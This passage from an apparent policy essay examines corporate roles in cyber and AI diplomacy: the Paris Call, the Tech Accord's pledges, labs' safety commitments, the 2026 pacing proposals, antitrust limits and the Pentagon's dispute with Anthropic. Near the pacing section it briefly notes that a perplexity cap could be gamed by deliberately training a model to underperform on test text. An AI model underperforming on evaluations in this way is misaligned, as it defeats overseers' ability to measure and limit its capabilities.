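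It only weakly constrains those that did join. In August 2026 the United States began to let vetted companies disrupt foreign criminal groups, which is in tension with the principle against private hacking back. As quoted in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Advancing cyber hygiene and speaking out on hack backs*, the principle concerns companies that act "for their own purposes or those of other non-State actors". The United States could reply that its contractors act for the government, and the wording supports that reply, but nobody has the authority to rule on it.

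#### What the working groups produced

In November 2020 the French foreign ministry announced six working groups, and companies led several of them. Microsoft, the Finnish security firm F-Secure and the University of Florence ran the group on international norms. The Russian security company Kaspersky and Cigref, a French association of large technology users, ran the one on supply chains (GulfTech News, *Paris Call Working Group 6*, 2021). Kaspersky knew the subject well and had a lot at stake, since the US government had banned its products from federal networks in 2017.

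The ministry also asked the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an association of companies, to lead the group studying how far UN cyber talks should include companies and civil society, as the association recounts in *The Third Anniversary of the Paris Call*.

The groups published reports and practical guidance in 2021, but it is hard to show that any government changed its behaviour as a result. One group designed an index to measure stability in cyberspace but found too little accessible data, according to GEODE's *Cyberstability Index Final Report* (2021). The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* recommended concrete goals for each working group and a central office to connect supporters.

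The clearest result concerns commercial surveillance vendors, which a later working group studied under the name "cyber mercenaries". In February 2024 Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of meetings about this market among governments, companies and civil society. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *Joint Communiqué of France and the United Kingdom on the Paris Conference* (2025) says the process builds on work the Paris Call started. By April 2025, 21 governments had backed the Pall Mall code of practice.

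Companies and campaigners helped shape the discussion, but the code's political commitments were made by governments. This was sensible, because governments license the vendors and are their main customers. However, the code is voluntary, and 21 governments signed it, far fewer than signed the vaguer Paris Call.

#### Where the Call stands now

The Paris Call still exists, but most of the new work happens in projects that grew out of it. In April 2025 its website, *For trust and security in cyberspace* (Paris Call, 2021), listed 81 states, 36 public authorities, 390 organisations and 706 companies. The total of 1,213 supporters is hardly more than the 1,200 that the Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2021) reported more than three years earlier. When the Call's organisers consulted this community about AI in early 2025, they received 50 responses.

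The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, has hosted the secretariat and moved the work towards AI. In July 2026 it held a roundtable with the French foreign ministry alongside the Global Mechanism's first plenary (United Nations, *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*, 2026). That month it also launched INTAiC, a network that collects evidence on the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and brings companies, governments and researchers together "on an equal footing" (Paris Peace Forum, 2026). The contributors named at the launch include Microsoft and several security firms, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The network was due to present its first results in November.

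### The case for including AI companies

The best-known argument for including companies in negotiations over AI is *The AI Power Paradox*, an August 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs by Ian Bremmer, founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. They argued that a few companies already exercise a kind of sovereignty over AI because they control the models, computing power and expertise. In their view, governments that negotiate without these companies would be making rules for a technology that governments neither run nor fully understand.

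Bremmer and Suleyman conceded that companies have no democratic legitimacy but thought AI governance would fail without them. They wanted companies to attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI, but not to have the rights of states. Governments would keep the final say and guard against undue influence.

They also proposed three kinds of institution. A scientific body would advise governments, much as the UN's climate panel does. Separate arrangements would keep the United States and China from an AI arms race. A Geotechnology Stability Board would respond to dangerous disruptions, on the model of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among large economies. The Financial Stability Board's members are central banks, finance ministries and regulators. Private banks have no seat, so the model supports consulting companies more than it supports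 letting them sign agreements.

Suleyman ran an AI company, Inflection, when the essay appeared and joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business. His commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, but its supporters have to show why companies need to sign an agreement when governments could hear their evidence and then regulate them, as Britain does with chemical plants.

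The best argument for including companies is that they can act faster than states. A national law can take years to pass, and the United States still has no licensing law for frontier models, whereas a lab can change its release policy in a day. If labs sign, their promises can take effect while legislatures are still debating. Other governments would also know exactly what each lab has accepted, which could help when its host state's rules are vague or secret.

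Most later proposals are more modest. Camelli and de Mooij want companies to take part in the UN's Global Dialogue, where participants sign no agreement. In *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, a Paris Call report, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) expect government meetings to remain "primary" while drawing on more outside advice. They also favour shared reporting systems and want developers to be open about breaches and misuse. Companies have useful knowledge to share in this way even without a seat in the negotiations, since they can see how attackers use their products.

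### From asking for restraint to showing it

The main difficulty in applying this argument to AI is that the companies' position is reversed. Smith asked governments to stop certain cyberattacks. If they had all agreed, Microsoft would have faced fewer attacks and gained more trust in its products, while giving up almost nothing that it sold. In a negotiation on frontier AI, the labs would have to make many of the most important promises, such as holding back a dangerous model, letting outsiders test it or protecting its weights.

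Proposals for an international inspectorate show the difference. Smith wanted a body like the IAEA to investigate governments. In May 2023, *Governance of superintelligence*, by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, also proposed a body like the IAEA, but to inspect and audit AI developers such as OpenAI. The proposal exempted models well below the level of superintelligence, which at the time included everything OpenAI sold.

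AI labs are more useful in negotiations than technology companies were in cyber talks. Microsoft's promise not to attack could not replace Russia's, because Microsoft was not the one attacking. A lab has decisive capability over the release of its own closed models, so its promise would achieve part of an agreement's purpose. The labs also know the models far better than most delegations would.

It also makes the labs less trustworthy as negotiators. Microsoft stood to gain from strict rules for states, so it had reason to argue for them. A lab generally gains from rules that delay it less, or that delay its competitors more. It might still support strict rules if it feared an accident, or if it wanted to be cautious without falling behind a less careful rival. Governments would have to work out the motive behind each proposal.

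The contrast between the two fields is imperfect. Spyware vendors would have to restrain themselves under any serious cyber agreement, and state hackers already misuse frontier models. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord still warns governments that lowering the threshold for offensive action risks escalation and harm to civilians. AI labs also have reason to ask governments for restraint, because officials may press them to remove safeguards for military or intelligence work.

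A good AI agreement would therefore contain promises from both labs and governments. Labs would test their models and hold back those that failed. Governments would agree not to use the models against civilian infrastructure and not to demand unsafe exceptions for themselves. Governments negotiating alone might well leave out their own promises, which is perhaps the best reason to have companies present.

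### Mandate, capture and conflicts of interest

Opponents' main objection to corporate seats is that nobody elected the companies. Eichensehr agrees that users have no vote in how a technology company is run unless they own shares. Users can leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a country, but they can seldom leave all the large technology companies at once without cutting themselves off from much of modern life.

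Companies answer to some people whom governments ignore. Eichensehr points out that the United States recognises no legal right of foreigners abroad to be free from its surveillance, while American companies risk losing them as customers. Many of the governments in UN talks are not democratic either. But the argument that companies answer to their customers is weaker for frontier AI than for email or social media, because a model can harm people who have never used it and so have no subscription to cancel, such as hospital patients whose records are locked in an AI-assisted attack.

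Eichensehr suggests that companies with the power of governments should accept some of the duties of governments, such as openness and fair procedures. In 2010, Google began publishing the requests it received from governments, and other companies followed. A lab that wanted a place in negotiations could do something similar by publishing its proposals and test results, except for details that would help attackers. This would make the lab more accountable, but governments should still keep the vote because the lab would have no mandate to decide for the public.

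Companies can capture a negotiation long before any vote, including through the research they fund. Microsoft has supported the Paris Peace Forum since 2018. It helped pay for the report by Rice and Lindsey Curtet and contributed to it, as did the security firms Trend Micro and WithSecure. Rice and Lindsey Curtet argue that AI governance concentrates on developers and overlooks the people who misuse their products, and that responsibility should be balanced between the two. That position suits a company that develops AI. However, they also describe mandatory reporting as useful and call for more openness from developers, which suits such a company much less. Researchers from universities and a UN institute contributed too. The funding does not prove that Microsoft shaped the conclusions, but a government reading the report should know about it.

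Supporters of inclusion reply that companies will influence the outcome with or without a seat. A lab without a seat can lobby its host state in private, and smaller countries will never learn what it asked for. A seat would bring some of those requests into the open. This argument is persuasive only if the lab must also disclose its private lobbying, because otherwise the seat would just give it a second way to influence the result.

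Choosing the companies would be difficult too. If seats went to the firms with the most capable models, nearly all would go to American and Chinese companies, giving even more weight to the two countries that already dominate the talks. The largest labs might also favour tests that smaller competitors could not afford. Inviting smaller developers, makers of open-weight models and independent researchers would help, because they could challenge the largest labs' claims.

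Bremmer and Suleyman's rule that governments keep the final say deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, since no lab could veto limits on itself. It does less to limit labs' influence over the drafting. If delegates must decide how capable a model has to be before it needs testing, they will rely on whoever understands the measurements. The United States and Britain can check a lab's advice with their own testers, but most other governments would have to trust either the lab or the state that hosts it.

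## The view that companies can bind themselves

Governments that must rely on a lab for information about its models might ask the lab for promises, without a treaty or a seat for the lab at the talks. A lab can change its conduct in a day, knows its models better than any regulator and can withhold one without anyone's permission. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Amodei writes that AI models could hardly program four years ago and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

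A company can make a promise quickly and can also withdraw it in a day. Technology companies have made public promises about cyberattacks since 2018 and about advanced AI since 2023, so there is now some evidence of how well companies keep them.

### The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's four pledges

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord answered two complaints about Microsoft. Its early proposals asked only states to restrain themselves, and some officials wanted to know why it had nothing to ask of industry. When Microsoft added norms for companies in 2016, critics asked why no other company had joined it. Tim Maurer recalls both complaints in War on the Rocks' *Private Companies Take the Lead on Cyber Security* (2018). In April 2018, 34 companies signed four pledges:

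- to protect all their users and customers everywhere, whatever the attacker's motive, and to build secure products;
- to oppose cyberattacks on innocent citizens and enterprises, and to guard their products against tampering;
- to help users, customers and developers protect themselves;
- to work with one another and with like-minded groups, for example by sharing information about threats.

The second pledge, known as "no offense", attracted the most attention. The companies signed this sentence: "We will not help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises from anywhere." The pledge is usually described more broadly than that. A Reuters report, which the World Economic Forum republished as *These large tech companies vow not to aid government cyber attacks* (2018), described a promise not to assist any government in offensive cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity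 Tech Accord's own annual report for its seventh year describes the signatories as committing "to not participate in offensive cyber operations".

The second pledge covers only citizens and enterprises, and a foreign army is neither, so a signatory could help its government break into an enemy's air-defence network without violating it. This fits awkwardly with the first pledge, because the Cybersecurity Tech Accord extends protection to every customer, "whether an individual, organization or government". If the enemy's defence ministry used the signatory's software, the company would have promised under the first pledge to try to protect the ministry while remaining free under the second to help attack it.

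The word "innocent" narrows the pledge again, because an agency that wants help can say that the target is a criminal. In *Microsoft's Tech Accord*, the human rights group Global Partners Digital asks who would decide which citizens and enterprises are innocent, and by what criteria. The group says that the word was reportedly added at the last minute, and that the pledge would have been a powerful defence of users' rights without it.

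The pledge also doesn't cover legal orders served on the company, which are the easiest way for a government to get someone's data. An agency that can read a suspect's email with a court's approval doesn't need anyone to launch a cyberattack.

Some Americans thought the companies had promised too much. Defense One's *Hey, Big Tech, Don't Abandon Uncle Sam's Cyber Warriors* (2018) argued that the pledge would weaken American deterrence and embolden adversaries. That objection is much stronger against the pledge as newspapers reported it than against the pledge as written. The Trump administration doesn't seem to have shared the concern. Mackie's *Microsoft Backs Cybersecurity Tech Accord* (2018) cites a New York Times report that Microsoft told the administration about the plan and heard no objection, so the pledge probably took little away from the US government.

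### Who signed, and why

Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez published the most detailed study of the Accord in 2020, as a chapter in the book edited by Broeders and van den Berg. They listed its 110 members as of 25 July 2019, with each one's main business, home region and date of joining. They also found 40 public statements by the companies about signing and read them for common themes.

| Region | Members | Members with a public statement |
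|---|---|---|
| United States | 63 | 15 |
| Western Europe | 24 | 15 |
| Eastern Europe | 15 | 9 |
| Asia | 4 | 1 |
| South America | 4 | 0 |

No Chinese, Russian or Israeli firm had joined, and neither had Google. The largest group was the 38 companies that sold information security. Half of them had published a statement, compared with 29 percent of the other signatories. In these statements, the companies disagreed about what they had signed. Some described it as an effort to fight cybercrime, others as an alliance, and one compared it to NATO's promise of collective defence. Smaller firms often used the occasion to present themselves alongside Microsoft and Facebook.

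Gorwa and Peez found no mechanism for holding signatories to their commitments. The agreement has a single line promising public reports on progress. By contrast, companies in the Global Network Initiative, an older alliance concerned with privacy and censorship, submit to an independent assessment every two years.

They looked for statements by searching online for each company's name with "Tech Accord", which may have missed some in other languages. Press releases also show how a company wants to be seen, not whether it has ever refused a government's request for help with an attack.

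They trace Microsoft's motives to 2007, when it became the first company to take part in PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained users' data from technology firms. The NSA did not have unrestricted access, but Microsoft was advertising that its customers' privacy was its priority when Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013, so it had a great deal of trust to win back.

Gorwa and Peez apply a model that Nicole Deitelhoff and Klaus Dieter Wolf developed for companies implicated in human rights abuses. In this model, a company first cooperates quietly, then makes concessions once the public finds out, then accepts the higher standard. Finally, it urges its competitors to do the same, so that none of them gains by ignoring the standard. Microsoft followed roughly this course. It joined other companies in asking the US government to limit surveillance, strengthened its encryption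 and then promoted rules for the whole industry. Brad Smith said the Accord was partly meant to "create a floor" that would prevent a race to the bottom.

Some of Gorwa and Peez's evidence doesn't fit the idea that companies signed mostly for good publicity. Seventy of the 110 companies published nothing about signing, including Facebook, Cisco, Dell and Hewlett Packard, which had the largest audiences. Gorwa and Peez therefore accept that some signers, particularly individuals such as Smith, may have been sincere. Maurer offers a simpler reason for the timing. WannaCry and NotPetya had recently cost companies billions, with FedEx and the shipping line Maersk reportedly losing about $300 million each, and company boards had begun to discuss cybersecurity. Global Partners Digital suspected that companies also wanted to show they could behave well without more regulation, as the EU's new data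 protection law was about to take effect.

### What the Accord has done since

Membership of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord has levelled off. An undated announcement from the Accord gave a total of 162 members, and the report for 2026 gives 150. Of those 150, 60 percent are in North America and only 5 percent are in Asia and the Pacific.

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's most practical result came in 2019. When the group reached 111 members, all of them agreed to adopt vulnerability disclosure policies, according to its *Leading by example*. These policies tell outside researchers how to report a flaw and what the company will do about it. Companies can usefully make this sort of promise to one another because they control the repairs and anyone can check whether the policy exists.

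Most of the Accord's later work is advice to governments. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's 2026 report calls for more support for the main public catalogue of software flaws and for similar security rules across the OECD countries. Under the "no offense" pledge, it lists only contributions to the Pall Mall Process, which concerns spyware. It does not assess whether any signatory has kept that pledge. The report measures the state of international cybersecurity on a "thermometer", which stands at 95 degrees. The reading is lower than in 2025 because the Accord changed the scale, although the report says that conditions have worsened.

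The Cybersecurity Tech Accord came close to being tested in August 2026. The day before President Trump signed the memorandum that lets vetted companies disrupt foreign criminal groups, the Accord published a statement that rejected private hacking back and said technology companies should not conduct offensive operations. The statement treated government-led disruption separately and accepted that it "may include lawfully bounded private-sector technical assistance". A signatory could cite that phrase if it gave the FBI technical help with such an operation. Breaking into the criminals' servers itself would be harder to defend, though the company could cite the 2018 text and argue that its targets were not innocent.

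Liebetrau and Monsees (2023) also point out in *Assembling Publics* that Microsoft presents itself as protecting people whom states have failed to protect, but protects them as users. When security is left to companies, it becomes partly a service provided under a customer agreement, whereas citizens can demand it from their government as a right.

### What AI companies have promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and make it easy for others to report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models could and could not do, support research on social risks, and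 apply AI to problems such as disease. Several promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market.

The same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members develop common safety practices and exchange information about threats. This is closer to the Tech Accord's pledge of cooperation than to a limit on what anyone may build. In February 2026, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft and 12 other firms formed the Trusted Tech Alliance, a broader group with shared principles for running technology infrastructure (Verdict, 2026).

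The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, go further. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explaining how the company would stay below them. Each also agreed that, in the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later. The first 16 included Zhipu, a Chinese lab, whereas the Tech Accord had no Chinese signatories.

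The frameworks mostly work the same way. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability or comes close to it, the company must apply stronger safeguards before continuing. The company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests, judges the results, and can revise the framework whenever it chooses.

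### How well they have kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had made the commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit only for conduct that companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

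The companies with zeros may still have guarded their weights, since a company can have good security and say little about it, sometimes for sensible reasons. The group also included firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, to which some of the promises were less relevant than to a frontier lab. Still, a foreign government can't rely on a company's promise if outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept it.

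*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or specified what capability would make it pause development. The study scored documents against a demanding standard, so a careful lab with a vague framework would do badly. But the missing pause thresholds matter, because the Seoul commitment not to develop a model has little effect unless a company has decided in advance when the commitment would apply.

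The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, assessed companies' conduct as well as their documents. In its December 2025 index, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+ each, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google denied breaking them. Elon Musk's xAI missed its own deadline for a final framework by about three months.

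Anthropic's record is more instructive, because the company had made one of the strictest promises. In 2023 it promised not to train a model unless it could show beforehand that its safeguards were adequate. Time reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this commitment. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead.

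Companies have generally been more willing to publish and share information than to say when they would stop. Publishing a framework takes some staff time, but obeying a pause threshold could mean giving up a product.

### The pacing proposals of late 2026

In September 2026, leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic called for AI development to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that labs had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding their models at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki published this days after OpenAI launched a new model with confident claims about its alignment. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, made his call in an essay that month. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training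 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he published a second part on 30 November.

#### Anthropic's delay

The second essay announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that it could improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

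Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The delay is meant to slow the cycle in which AI systems help build better ones.

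Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modeled the effect on the outside world in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The two assessments are compatible. A six-week delay could lose Anthropic much of its lead and still hardly slow the frontier, because its smaller-scale research continues and its competitors haven't stopped. The forecast depends on a model of how AI research speeds itself up, so the exact number deserves little weight. It also covers only the delay in training, not any benefit from better security or alignment, which were the delay's main purpose. A lab that uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of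 its model weights may have done a lot of good even if the frontier hardly slows.

#### OpenAI's shared limits

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards work before passing each limit (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it vastly exceeded their understanding (quoted in Faisal, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in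 Control*, 2026).

Labs would need a common yardstick. Pachocki had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, a week earlier (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). A model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

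exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ* )

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity that no lab's model could go below until the lab had proved that its safeguards work. Perplexity takes little computing power to measure, and it tends to fall steadily as labs put more computing power into pretraining, so they could predict when they would reach the limit.

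Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

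Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab that reached a limit on perplexity could stop improving its pretraining and spend the money on reinforcement learning instead, and its models would grow more dangerous while their measured perplexity stayed the same. The lab could also deliberately train a model to predict the test text badly. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that language models were already better than people at predicting the next token, so perplexity is also an odd way to measure distance from human ability.

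Kaplan's case against perplexity as the sole measure looks strong, but shared limits could still be based on tests of specific abilities, such as the simulated network attacks that British and American officials already run. Labs would find these tests harder to agree on, since each would know which ones its own models were about to fail.

### What restraint costs

These records can test the argument that companies can afford to bind themselves in cyberspace but not in AI. The claim about cyberspace mostly holds. The Tech Accord's members sell software, security, cloud services and equipment, and few of them earned much from helping governments attack innocent people. Gorwa and Peez sorted the members into nine kinds of business, none of which was for spyware vendors or defence contractors. The companies that would have lost money by signing apparently didn't sign.

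Even so, cyber pledges can be expensive to keep. Fixing flaws for every customer takes engineers, and Microsoft had charged for Windows XP fixes that its own proposal would have required it to provide to everyone. A company that declined work under the new American programme might also lose favour with a large customer. The pledges look undemanding partly because the companies worded them so carefully.

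Restraint costs AI labs much more when it means delaying or withholding the models they sell, and the cost depends heavily on what competitors do. If every lab waited six weeks, each would lose some revenue but keep its place, and dangerous abilities would be delayed by much more than two or three days. If one lab waits alone, it bears the cost while everyone shares the small benefit. Kaplan's explanation for dropping the 2023 commitment follows the same reasoning.

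Anthropic's delay nevertheless counts against the strongest version of the argument, that no lab would ever give up something valuable unless forced. The company delayed its next model voluntarily, nine months after deciding that binding itself alone made little sense. Self-interest could also explain the delay, since better security protects the weights, the company's most valuable property, and a reputation for caution may win customers and goodwill in Congress. But much the same was true of Microsoft after PRISM, and a promise can be useful to the world even when it also suits the company. The delay doesn't show that a lab would hold back for six months, or while a rival was overtaking it.

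Many AI promises are also easy to keep. Sharing information about attacks, publishing test results and accepting reports of flaws burden a lab about as little as the Tech Accord's pledges burden its signatories. The useful distinction is therefore between promises that leave a company's main product alone and those that delay or limit it. Cyber pledges rarely include the second kind, but an effective agreement on frontier AI would have to.

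### Antitrust limits on joint restraint

If no lab wants to delay its next model alone, the leading labs could agree to do so jointly, but American competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay models would look a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint under the Sherman Act by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

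This suspicion has a basis. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment. The carmakers had presented their agreement as cooperation on a public problem, but the government said the agreement had delayed the solution. Labs that agreed to slow down could similarly restrict competition, for instance by choosing a limit that the leader had already passed and its challengers had not.

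Some joint measures would be legal. Courts often accept technical standards that improve safety and leave companies free to compete, so an agreement on how to test models would be legally safer than one on when to release them. In 2014 the federal competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The law therefore makes it harder for companies to cooperate in ways that would cost them more money, such as delaying a release. A lab may also delay its own model without consulting anyone, as Anthropic did, although a regulator might see a public offer to wait if competitors wait as an invitation to collude.

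Governments can remove most of the antitrust difficulty. Congress could exempt a safety agreement from the antitrust laws or write its limits into law, and companies are generally free to lobby together for either. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve some voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.

The labs' leaders have called for outside rules as well as voluntary commitments. In his September essay, Pachocki asked for voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. He and Altman have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for rules. A legal limit would also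 cover labs that refuse to sign voluntary commitments, but it would require a government able to make an unwilling lab obey.

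## Can a government compel an AI company on its territory?

In 2026 the United States repeatedly tried to make frontier labs do things they did not want to do. The results matter for international agreements, because a government can promise other countries only what it can get its own labs to do. The sample is small, covering two companies and one administration over less than five months, but court records and a leaked order show in unusual detail what officials demanded and what they got.

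### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and that the Pentagon's version came with looser terms than the commercial one. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision.

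In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on the use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

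On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could expose military systems to dangers such as spying or sabotage. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

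Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems.

This punished Anthropic without giving Hegseth what he had asked for. The company kept its two restrictions, and the Pentagon gave up a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite". The government's only threat of real compulsion was to invoke the Defense Production Act, which it did not do.

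Competition among the labs helped the Pentagon more than the threats did. OpenAI signed its own contract to supply classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A government with several willing suppliers can do without one that refuses, but it has less choice when the lab it banned is ahead of the others. Pentagon officials kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the ban, and by August the government was discussing sensitive uses of the company's Mythos model. The Cairo Review also cites reports from early June that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

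### What two courts decided

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, which send disputes to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It has won one and, so far, lost the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models through a back door after delivery, which the government later backed away from. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust the company. Lin added that the Pentagon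 was free to buy AI from another supplier.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one against Anthropic in a case concerning a 2018 law on supply-chain security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk in the Pentagon's systems. Restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract ruled out using Claude in a military operation then under way overseas. The majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI regulation.

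Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The courts applied different laws and also saw the facts differently. Lin found that the two military restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. She traced one much-cited refusal, at the government's public health agency, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model. The appeals court's worry still has some merit, because a lab can train a model to refuse certain tasks before handing it over. The buyer cannot be sure that testing will find every such refusal. The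 government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The risk is therefore a poor reason to single out Anthropic, but it means that a state may not fully control a model it has bought.

The Pentagon's supporters think the California ruling missed this problem. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of technology the armed forces depend on. The technology industry objects that almost any supplier might now be at risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the appeals ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

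For now, the government can use one statute to exclude a lab from military systems because the lab insists on a contract term, but it cannot use the other to ban contractors from doing any business with the lab. Neither ruling lets the government make the lab remove the term.

### The June order and the letter to Anthropic

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for labs to give officials access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a new law or an existing statute to support it, and the order named no such statute.

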